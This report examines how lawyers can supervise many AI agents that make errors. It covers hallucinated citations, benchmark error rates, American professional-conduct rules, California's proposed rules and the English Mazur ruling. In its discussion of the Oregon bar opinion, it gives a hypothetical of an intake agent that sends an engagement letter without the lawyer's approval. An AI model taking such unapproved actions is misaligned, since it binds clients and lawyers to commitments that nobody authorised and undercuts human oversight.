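# Supervising Many Error-Prone AI Assistants: Lessons from Legal Ethics

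## Why many AI assistants are hard for one person to supervise

Lawyers have long delegated work to junior colleagues and clerks while remaining responsible for the result. They now delegate to AI systems as well, and one lawyer can start many of these systems at once. Each works quickly and makes mistakes. As the supervisor, the lawyer directs the work and is responsible for it, whether people or software produced it. This is difficult because the amount of work grows with the number of assistants, while the supervisor's time and attention stay the same.

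An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and carries out several steps towards it, often using other software, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce plausible new text. A simple chatbot built on the same model answers a question and stops. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as planning and adapting over long sequences of actions, with only occasional human checks. Its opening example is an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run in 2025. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted and adjusted the stock. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did much better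 in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, so good work on one task was weak evidence about the next.

In law, the goal is usually a document. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, found that agents given a client's file and an instruction read the file, ran some analysis with code and wrote a draft. They went back to check and revise the draft in only a smaller share of runs. The lawyer who receives it has approved none of the agent's choices about which documents to open, which search to run or when to stop looking. Meyers and Adler (2026), of the law firm Akerman, write in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of a single answer.

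Language models also hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact. American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, with references that let anyone look them up. In the best-known legal example of hallucination, the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer cited a supposed 2018 appeals decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, that ChatGPT had invented. Verification, which means comparing a piece of work with a source independent of the AI system that produced it, would have exposed the fake in minutes. The judge attached the fake decision's text to the June 2023 sanctions opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded that text as real law and took a few days to remove it. By June 2026, more than a thousand American cases involving AI hallucinations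 were on record, counting only those that somebody noticed and a court reported.

### How a lawyer comes to run many agents

Software companies now sell AI agents that work in parallel. Harvey, whose AI tools many large law firms use, invites lawyers to "Hand off one task or ten." A team of its agents splits a large task and works on the parts at the same time, while other agents run reports and reviews on a schedule. Harvey's *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* reports that legal teams had built more than 25,000 custom agents on the company's platform by May 2026. This is the vendor's own figure, and it does not show how many agents any one lawyer runs.

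Lawyers also build such arrangements themselves. Zack Shapiro, who practises at a small American firm, wrote a widely read article about using Claude in place of specialist legal software. Artificial Lawyer's *Lawyer Uses Claude Skills, Legal World Loses It…* (2026) quotes Shapiro on his method, which uses custom instruction files that encode "my preferred formats, my voice, and my judgment". Any number of agents can follow the same file.

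Some firms have gone further and dropped associates, the junior lawyers a firm employs. Lawyerist Podcast's *Army of AI Associates Available 24/7* (2026) features Acevedo Belt, a Miami firm staffed entirely by senior lawyers, which uses AI for the work associates once did. In one deal, a single lawyer managed the process with five of the country's largest firms on the other side. Brian Belt, a founding partner, compares giving the tools to an unsupervised junior to "giving a 10-year-old a chainsaw" and thinks they work best when experienced lawyers use them.

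Running many AI agents is easier than finding people to read their results. In *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Vals AI's test of agents on legal work with files, a top-ranked model took about 29 minutes and cost about $10.55 per task. At that pace, an agent would finish 16 tasks in eight hours, and a lawyer can start a second agent as easily as the first.

### How this differs from a team of junior lawyers

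A fair objection is that people make mistakes too, and firms have long managed them. *Supervising unreliable experts*, an essay by yondonfu, argues that any specialist is an unreliable expert, and that organisations cope through reporting lines, peer review, exercises in which colleagues attack a plan to find its flaws, and reviews after the event. There is evidence that lawyers often make mistakes in legal research. In Vals AI's 2025 study, *VLAIR*, lawyers and four AI products answered 200 questions on American legal research, and an answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained no incorrect element. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reported 80% accuracy for its tool and 71% for the lawyers. Although a vendor chose to publicise this comparison, it still shows that a high error rate alone does not set agents apart from staff.

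The speed and polish of AI assistants' work make it hard to supervise. A junior lawyer who is out of their depth tends to deliver late, ask questions or write a hesitant draft, and a partner learns to read those signs. An AI assistant's draft arrives on time and reads well whether or not it is right. It may also contain more to check than earlier AI drafts did. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared successive versions of ChatGPT and found that newer ones put more case citations into each document and cited less famous cases. The oldest models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations by later sources, while the median for a later generation was as low as 105. Lawyers often know landmark cases from memory but have to look up obscure ones.

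Forty agents running on one model also share its weak spots, unlike forty junior lawyers, who have had different educations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references in academic writing, gave ten models identical prompts and found that the share of made-up references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, depending on the model. A firm that runs all its agents on a poor model gets that model's high error rate from every one of them. In legal work, Grupen and colleagues found that one model did best on regulatory work, another on corporate transactions and a third on privacy and tax. Shared instructions can also give many agents the same fault, since a mistake in a file like Shapiro's would pass into the work of every agent that follows it. Such shared-cause errors, in which one fault spoils many items at once, are rarer among people, who sometimes notice that an instruction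 makes no sense.

Supervisors also cannot use the threat of discipline to deter an agent from making errors. A junior lawyer knows before writing a brief that inventing a case could lead to dismissal and end their career. An agent, in the words of Meyers and Adler, has "no license to lose or judgment to train". The supervisor can rewrite its instructions, change the model or stop using it. These repairs are useful, but they don't deter the agent, and any penalty for the error falls on a person. The supervisor can't count on an agent to remember last week's correction either, so somebody has to write it into the instructions of every agent that needs it.

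### A running example

A small calculation shows how these features combine. Its figures are illustrative round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a lawyer runs 40 agents and each produces 10 items a day, for a total of 400. An item is a unit of work that a person can check separately, such as a letter, a research note or a citation. Of these items, 5%, or 20, contain an error that matters. The lawyer reviews everything and has a miss rate of 10%, which means passing one flawed item in ten as correct. On average, 20 × 0.10 = 2 flawed items get through each day. An error that passes every check and reaches a court, a client or another outsider is an escaped error.

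The average is two missed errors a day, but a supervisor may care more about the chance of a day with none. Each item has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 probability of being flawed and going unnoticed. If errors are independent, the chance that none of the 400 items contains a missed error is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87% each working day. Independence is the most doubtful assumption here, because agents that share a model or an instruction will tend to fail together. The average would still be two, but there would be more days with no missed errors and some days with many.

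At 6 minutes an item, reviewing one day's output of 400 items takes 40 hours, a full working week for one person. A reviewer with eight hours a day and no other duties could keep up with 80 items a day, the output of eight agents. In this example, the reviewer's span of supervision, the number of workers that one supervisor can effectively oversee, is therefore eight.

More accurate agents help less than one might hope. If only 1% of items were flawed, the expected number of flawed items the reviewer misses would fall to 0.4 a day. The chance of missing at least one would fall to about 33% a day but would still be about 86% over a five-day week. The review would still take 40 hours a day, because the reviewer does not know in advance which four items are flawed.

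### Measured error rates of legal AI tools

How realistic the 5% figure is depends on the tool, the task and, most of all, what the researchers counted as an error.

The most cited figures are now out of date. They come from *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools in the spring of 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. All three used retrieval-augmented generation, which means they searched a legal database and then wrote an answer from the documents they found. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on how the tools performed. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of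 the time.

In that study, an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three, which is where the often-quoted range of 17% to 33% comes from. A single false statement was enough to make the whole answer a hallucination. This put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers also take longer to check.

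Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues considered this kind of error potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a reader has to open the source and understand it to see the problem. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that at least one lawyer told a court that the advertising had been a reason to rely on the tool, and was later fined $3,500.

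The vendors have since replaced or rebuilt these products, so beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* advises caution with the old numbers. The same post notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. The case shows that the problem persists, but a single brief is not enough to estimate how often it occurs.

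Liu and colleagues gave eight general-purpose ChatGPT models, released between late 2023 and late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures are lower bounds on the error rate, because the study counted a real case as correct even if it did not support the point it was cited for. The risk for a whole brief is also higher than the rate per citation. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at a rate of 6.57%, and about a 22% chance at 1.23%.

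Newer general models do better on some tests. In OpenAI's own evaluation, which was not specific to legal work, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (InfoQ, 2026).

Letting a system take many steps can make matters worse, but it doesn't always. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers agents that search the web at length and write a report with sources, again outside law. It counted web addresses that the system had made up as errors, but not real ones that had gone dead. The two research agents made up 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Google's agent also gave 113 addresses per question, or about 15 made-up ones in each report.

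Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is the closest match to the work lawyers delegate. In each task, an agent receives a client's file and must produce a finished document. AI judges grade the document against experts' list of requirements, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. In the first results, which Grupen and colleagues published in May 2026, the best model passed 7.1% of tasks. In November, Vals AI reported that the leading model passed 27.1%, although it met 96.3% of the individual requirements. Such a gap is expected for long documents. If a task has 30 requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 30 only 21% of the time.

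Failing a requirement may mean leaving something out, which is a different fault from making something up. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* separates the two. It uses 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, and its judges also compare each document with the client's file. A hallucination counts as material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and a document that contains one scores zero. The setup differs from that of Vals AI, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Some of the results for models released in autumn 2026:

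| Model and setting | Tasks passed in full | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the requirements than any other model on the published leaderboard, but it also had the largest number of material hallucinations. A supervisor who judged the models' work by whether it included every expected point would have rated Muse Spark 1.3 highest.

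By these results, the 5% in the running example is about right for single citations but far too low for long documents, most of which will need some correction. The amount of invented content depends heavily on the model. If each of the 40 agents completed one task of this kind a day, the 40 documents would contain about one material hallucination in total with Astra for Law 6.2 and about 67 with Muse Spark 1.3.

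## Who answers for delegated legal work

When an AI agent invents a court decision, the people who used the agent answer to courts and regulators. Several lawyers may have handled the document, each with different duties. Suppose one of the 40 agents in the running example drafts a brief (the written argument a party gives the judge) for an American federal court, and the brief cites a case that does not exist. The associate who assigned the task skims the draft and passes it to a partner, who signs and files it, but neither lawyer looks up the case.

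Two sets of rules apply to these lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association, writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and many states change the wording. A lawyer who breaks a state's version faces discipline ranging from a reprimand to loss of the right to practise. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in federal civil cases, and the judge hearing the case enforces it.

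### Competence and candour

Model Rule 1.1 requires competent work, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. An official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer can violate the rule unknowingly. The associate believed that the case was real, but looking it up would have taken minutes, and skipping that step falls short of reasonable thoroughness. The partner fell short in the same way. But a lawyer who opens a real decision and misreads a difficult passage may still have worked competently.

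Model Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court. They must also correct any false statement of material fact or law that they made to the court earlier. "Knowingly" requires actual knowledge, which a disciplinary body may infer from the circumstances. On the day of filing, neither lawyer knew that the case was fake, so the ban on false statements probably does not apply to them. But if opposing counsel writes a week later that she cannot find the case, and the partner looks and cannot find it either, the duty to correct applies. Staying silent at that point would be a much more serious breach than the original carelessness.

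### Answering for other people's work

Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. It also requires anyone who directly supervises another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that this lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 sets matching duties for the work of nonlawyers, such as paralegals, investigators and outside contractors. Together these make up the reasonable-efforts duty.

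The duty concerns the supervisor's own conduct. In the example, a disciplinary body would ask whether, before the brief arrived, the firm had a policy on checking citations in AI drafts, whether anyone had trained the associate to follow it, and whether the partner had ever checked that people did. A partner who had taken these steps may have met the duty even though a false citation got out, and one who had taken none of them may have breached it even if, by luck, no false citation ever got out.

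Both rules also make a supervisor responsible for the other person's act itself if the supervisor orders or ratifies it. Telling the associate to file tonight and skip the citation check would be an order. Asking for ten supporting cases is not an order to invent one. Ratifying means knowingly approving the specific conduct, as when the partner learns that the case is fake and decides to leave it in. Partners, managers and direct supervisors are also responsible if they know of the conduct in time to avoid or reduce the harm and take no reasonable action. This would apply to a partner who reads opposing counsel's letter on Tuesday and lets Friday's hearing go ahead on the false citation.

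All of these situations require the supervisor to know something, so they fit large volumes of AI work poorly. The reviewer in the running example misses two flawed items a day on average without knowing which two, and so has not ordered or ratified the errors or had a chance to correct them. Under the ABA's comments on Rule 5.1, however, a subordinate's misconduct can reveal a failure of supervision even when the supervisor did not know about it. Discipline for someone running many agents is therefore likely to depend on how well they arranged the checking. The Model Rules leave it to other law to decide whether the firm also owes the client damages.

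The associate cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the supervisor, because Rule 5.2 requires lawyers to follow the rules even when they act on someone else's instructions. The rule protects a subordinate only if the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question of professional duty. How closely to check an internal research note might be such a question, but whether a lawyer may cite a case that nobody has found is not. A paralegal in the associate's place would have no licence at risk, and the supervising lawyer would bear more of the responsibility under Rule 5.3.

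### The signing duty

Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign every paper filed for a represented party. A lawyer who signs or files the paper, or later relies on it in argument, certifies several things about it after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", including that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and an invented decision provides neither. The test is objective, so a partner who honestly trusted the associate still fails it if a reasonable lawyer would have checked.

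In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and nondelegable, and held that Rule 11, as then worded, allowed sanctions only against the individual who signed. A 1993 amendment extended responsibility to the signer's firm in all but exceptional cases, but left the signer's own duty in place. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), a federal appeals court applied that duty strictly and upheld sanctions against lawyers who had signed a complaint relying on another lawyer's inquiry. The committee that drafted the modern rule did, however, list reliance on another member of the bar among the circumstances a judge may consider. An AI agent is not a member of the bar, so a signer who relies on one has a weaker excuse than the lawyers in *Garr* had.

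The reasonable-efforts duty therefore covers how a partner runs the practice over months, while the signing duty covers one document on the day it is signed. A partner who runs an excellent training programme but signs a brief without reading it has breached the signing duty. Another partner might personally check every citation in that brief and still breach the reasonable-efforts duty because the rest of the team has no instructions.

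Rule 11 covers court filings but not client letters, contracts or research notes, and the documents that parties exchange before trial have their own signing rule. Most of the 400 items a day in the running example probably fall outside Rule 11, so only the duties of competence and reasonable efforts govern them. Rule 11 applies to each filing separately, so a lawyer who signs 12 briefs in a day owes 12 reasonable inquiries. A shortage of time can count among the circumstances that determine what is reasonable, but it is an unconvincing excuse for a lawyer who created the shortage by starting so many agents.

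### Assistant, tool or outside service

If the partner had run the agent without involving an associate, Rules 5.1 and 5.2 would not cover how the brief was written. Whether Rule 5.3 applied would depend on the AI agent's legal status, a question American bar associations have answered differently.

One answer is to treat the agent like a nonlawyer assistant. The Florida Bar came close to this in a January 2024 ethics opinion, which acknowledged that Florida's version of Rule 5.3 defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person but found many of the standards for assistants useful as guidance for generative AI. The Model Rule presents a similar difficulty because it refers to a nonlawyer whom the lawyer employs, retains or associates with, and to "the person's conduct". Supporters of applying the rule to AI can point out that in 2012 the ABA changed its title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer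 Assistance" and added comments on outside services such as online document storage. But people or companies provide those services, so the change is better evidence that the rule covers the vendor than that it covers the software.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a formal opinion approved in February, covers chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and client intake. It emphasizes the vendors, applying Rule 5.3 to the companies that provide the chatbots and listing checks on their references, security and hiring. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, interprets the opinion as calling for supervision of the provider, without treating the agent itself as an assistant.

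That reading fits most, but not all, of the opinion. The Oregon State Bar gives the example of an agent whose goal is to turn an enquirer into a client. The agent creates further agents to collect details, draft an engagement letter and update the firm's records. One of them may send the letter without asking the lawyer, and the recipient may reasonably conclude that they now have a lawyer. Checking the vendor's hiring would not prevent this. The Bar therefore also advises, based on Rule 5.3, that a lawyer approve a chatbot's autonomous actions. Approving those actions comes close, in practice, to supervising the agent directly.

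California treats the agent as part of the lawyer's own work. The State Bar of California's ethics committee states in a footnote to the Bar's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". The committee applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to the people who use AI, through firm policies and training. It also warns junior lawyers that a supervisor's instruction to use an agent does not excuse them from judging whether that use is proper.

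These answers can lead to different results. If the agent is an assistant, a lawyer who chose it carefully, instructed it well and checked a sensible share of its work can argue that those efforts were reasonable, even though one invented case got through. If it is a tool, the draft is the lawyer's own, and the question is whether the lawyer was thorough enough before using the draft. If it is a vendor's service, the lawyer's effort goes towards contracts and credentials, which matter for confidentiality but will not expose a fake case in a particular brief. The lawyer described earlier who relied on a vendor's promise of "hallucination-free" citations was still fined.

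The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, does not settle the matter. The ethics committee addressed a lawyer's own use of AI under the duty of competence, and applied Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to firm policies, staff training and vendor vetting. It did not discuss AI agents separately.

| Guidance | Work covered | Main basis for supervising the AI | What a lawyer must review or approve |
|---|---|---|---|
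| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Generative AI in any legal work | Competence, with Rules 5.1 and 5.3 for staff and vendors | Material for a court; otherwise it depends on the tool and task |
| Oregon Opinion 2026-208 | Marketing and client-intake chatbots, including those with agents | Rule 5.3, mainly through the vendor | Chatbot communications, and preferably any autonomous action |
| California guidance (2026) | Any legal work, with advice on agents throughout | Competence | All outputs, decisions, advice and filings |

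California's position seems the soundest for drafting, because it covers lawyers who work alone and does not require reading "nonlawyer" to include software. The rules on assistants still offer useful methods, such as clear instructions and closer checks on an untested worker. Whether the software counts as an assistant hardly matters for the false citation, because the partner signed the brief, but it matters more for work that nobody files.

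### California's proposed rules and the objection to them

The State Bar of California also has the strictest guidance on agents. It tells lawyers not to let an agent make substantive legal decisions, give legal advice, or prepare and file court papers without meaningful supervision and review. An agent must never file a document or communicate with a court on its own. The State Bar also tells lawyers to supervise agents more closely the more autonomy they have, and to reassess them periodically because vendors keep updating their systems.

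This is advice on existing duties. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court also asked the committee to draft changes to the rules themselves and to address agentic AI. The committee chose to add AI to the existing rules, mostly through new comments, rather than write a separate AI rule.

A proposed comment to California's Rule 1.1 would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, argues that this requirement defeats the purpose of agents. A lawyer might tell an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and draft a response, and the agent would make many choices along the way that the lawyer never sees. Errors from those earlier steps may stay hidden if the lawyer checks only the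 finished draft, but if the lawyer retraces every step, the agent has saved no time. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services to litigators, and so has an interest in the outcome, but the argument deserves an answer.

Stephens expects such a rule to spread beyond California, because firms with offices in several states tend to set up their tools to meet the strictest state's rules. Other lawyers might ignore it. Stephens also asks who is supervising when an agent runs overnight, and what adequate supervision means for software that works faster than people can follow.

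In June 2026 the committee approved a revised text without the wording that Stephens quotes. The comment would now require professional judgment over "all aspects" of the use of technology, including inputs and outputs. It would no longer require verification of every output, but it also covers earlier steps in the process, so it could make the problem of unseen steps worse.

The most detailed reply comes from Morris (2026), who supports the changes. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, written to the ethics committee in a personal capacity, Morris agrees that "all aspects" is too broad if it means reconstructing computations that no lawyer can inspect, but says that reviewing only the final product may be too little for a risky task. Morris would limit the duty to material aspects and make the amount of review depend on the risk. The factors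 would include the importance of the task, the agent's autonomy and access, how easily a lawyer can trace its sources, and how much harm an error would cause. Formatting a document would need little review. A person would have to approve filings, client advice and irreversible actions beforehand.

Stephens's dilemma mostly disappears for the false citation, because the error is visible in the finished brief and a lawyer can look the case up without knowing how the agent found it. The dilemma is real for omissions. Morris gives the example of a system that leaves out a decisive record, and every sentence in such a draft can still be accurate. To catch the omission, a supervisor needs some information about the agent's process, such as a list of the documents it opened and the searches it ran. Reading that list takes far less time than repeating the work, so proportionate review answers much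 of the objection. However, an agent that keeps no usable record of its steps would remain hard to supervise without unreasonable effort.

Another Californian proposal, a new comment to Rule 3.3, has had less attention but may matter more in court. It would make verification part of the duty of candour by requiring lawyers to ensure, before filing, that no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The partner in the example would then have breached that duty on filing, whereas under the Model Rule there was probably no breach until opposing counsel's letter arrived.

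None of this was in force when the second public comment period closed on 6 August 2026. The California Supreme Court must approve changes to the state's rules of professional conduct. An overlapping bill, SB 574, had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none. On 5 August the Assembly's appropriations committee put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost money. The 2 July version of the bill would amend section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11, to require lawyers to personally read and verify the authorities cited in court filings. This would replace part of a flexible "reasonable inquiry" with a fixed task.

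### England: the *Mazur* case

In 2025 and 2026, English courts considered a related question about human staff, which was whether unqualified employees may start and run routine court claims under a solicitor's supervision. Firms had long let them do so. But the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, including "the conduct of litigation", to authorised people such as solicitors. With some exemptions, anyone else who carries on a reserved activity commits a crime. The leading decision is the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), usually known as *Mazur*.

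The case began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed more than £50,000 in unpaid fees from two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim form and submitted it through the court's website. Middleton did not hold the certificate that a practising solicitor needs. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had allowed the firm to employ Middleton on condition that Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director, supervised the work. The two spoke regularly about individual cases and met every month. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected that Middleton was conducting litigation illegally.

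In September 2025 the High Court accepted their view of the law, with Mr Justice Sheldon holding that an unauthorised person may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation, but may not conduct it under a solicitor's supervision. He did not decide which of the two Middleton had done. The SRA had told Goldsmith Bowers in December 2024 that it saw no breach, but argued for the stricter view in court. Firms and charities across the country had to ask whether their staff were committing an offence every time they issued a claim.

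The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, split the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" in two. "Conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as issuing a claim or serving documents. "Carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. A clerk can therefore perform the tasks while the solicitor carries on the litigation. On this analysis Ashall, who had told the court that he had conduct of the case, was conducting it, even though Middleton had done most of the work.

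History supported this reading. Solicitors had delegated work to unqualified clerks since Victorian times, and the courts had accepted this, with the solicitor remaining responsible. Sir Colin found no sign that Parliament meant to make the practice criminal in 2007. In two more recent cases, *Ndole* and *Baxter*, the courts had ruled against unqualified people, but those people were working for parties without a lawyer. Such a party has a personal right to run their own case and cannot delegate that right. Because no solicitor was responsible, the courts had asked whether the helper had taken responsibility for the step or had done something purely mechanical, like a postal worker delivering an envelope.

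But a solicitor's name on the file is not enough. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with the result, said the question in each case is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, the unauthorised person is committing an offence.

The judges also considered how closely a solicitor must supervise. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before a clerk issues it. The SRA then accepted an exception for simple cases, such as routine debt claims, if the firm had rigorous controls. The Court of Appeal held that the Act does not require even that much prior approval. Some work will need approval in advance, but for routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of the clerk's output may be enough. The court left the details to the regulators.

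In the version first handed down, the Court of Appeal's judgment in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026) made delegation lawful "provided" that the solicitor put appropriate supervision in place. Read literally, this meant that poor supervision could turn a clerk's work into a crime. According to Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application*, the court told the parties on 22 April that it disagreed with the Law Society's analysis of the judgment, and it made small changes to remove the ambiguity. The revised text treats supervision arrangements as a matter of regulation, so a solicitor who really keeps responsibility but supervises badly faces discipline, and the clerk does not face prosecution for the poor supervision.

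The regulator, the SRA, followed with details in *Effective supervision* in June 2026. Firms must choose their supervision arrangements, including how many people each supervisor can handle, according to risk, and should record their reasons. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the SRA may act where an unauthorised person decides strategy or deals with courts and opponents as though in charge of the case.

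### Whether *Mazur* applies to AI agents

Part of the reasoning applies easily to AI. If doing a task and being responsible for it are separate things, the solicitor's responsibility should not depend on whether a clerk or a computer did the task. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026) states that AI has "no separate legal personality" and that solicitors remain accountable however they prepared the work. The criminal question will also arise less often than one might expect. The Court of Appeal listed legal advice, letters to the other side and gathering evidence among the kinds of work that are unlikely to count as conducting litigation, so using an agent only to draft such material is unlikely to involve the offence.

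The difficulty begins when an agent takes formal steps in a case. Akber Datoo, who heads a legal technology firm and sits on the Law Society's council, describes a system that chooses the next procedural step, writes the court document and triggers its filing, while a named solicitor gives it only nominal review. Datoo compares that solicitor to a fuse, which absorbs the failure but does not direct the current. A human clerk who took over a case in this way would be committing the offence, but software cannot commit an offence. *Mazur* does not settle whether the solicitor would still be carrying on the litigation or, if not, whether someone else would be, such as the employee who started the agent or the company that operates it, so a court would have to decide.

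The court's tolerance of light supervision does not automatically extend to AI agents, because it grew out of experience with human clerks. Under the SRA guidance, a firm can check a smaller share of the work of someone with a long record of doing similar work well. Supervision should always include some direct discussion, and the people under supervision should raise problems early and admit when they need help. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, which makes the agent's past record a less reliable guide. A supervisor can ask an agent about its work, but the answer comes from the same system that may have made the error. English solicitors who delegate to agents can rely on *Mazur* for the principle that they remain responsible, but to justify checking only a sample, they would need evidence about the agent itself.

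The SRA has set a stricter standard for citations. It expects solicitors to be sure that every case they name in a submission is genuine and relevant and has a reference others can verify. Supervisors may themselves be in breach if false citations from junior or unauthorised colleagues reach a court without adequate review.

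## What the record of sanctions shows

Courts and regulators rarely look into how a lawyer supervised delegated work until something goes visibly wrong. With AI, the visible error is usually a false citation in a court filing. Judges have now written about enough of these errors to show how supervision tends to fail, although the cases that reach a judge are far from representative of lawyers' work with AI.

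### A growing list of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of these decisions, a public database called AI Hallucination Cases. It lists decisions from any country in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content made up by AI. Most entries concern invented cases, and others concern false quotations, misdescribed rulings or invented evidence. An opponent's accusation is not enough for inclusion, but Charlotin does include some decisions in which the judge discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. The database leaves out false citations that no court connected with AI.

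The database held 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. It held 234 in late July, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), and 712 at the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's own page listed 1,522 at the end of May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases there as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. On these figures, the database gained about two cases a day in early summer 2025, three a day in the rest of that year and five a day in 2026. The pace has held steady through 2026, but it partly reflects how fast Charlotin and his informants can find decisions.

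Other counts differ, even for the same country and week. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found warnings about unverifiable citations on 889 American decisions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw, while Charlotin listed 1,058. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152. Anyone who searches only one service for a state's cases will miss many of them.

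Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, up from the two or three cases Lee knew of in February 2025. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee provisionally attributes 64 of them to people without a lawyer, 18 to lawyers or their teams, and 18 to mixed or unclear authorship. The SRA, the solicitors' regulator, has also received 42 reports of possible AI misuse. These reports are allegations. One incident can produce both a report and a tracker entry, so adding the two figures could count some incidents twice.

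### Warnings, fines and heavier penalties

Many entries in Charlotin's database record no punishment. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 30 involved people representing themselves and 20 involved lawyers. Judges issued a warning or admonishment in 18 cases. Only five cases ended in a fine or an order to pay costs, ranging from 100 Canadian dollars to 22,749 US dollars.

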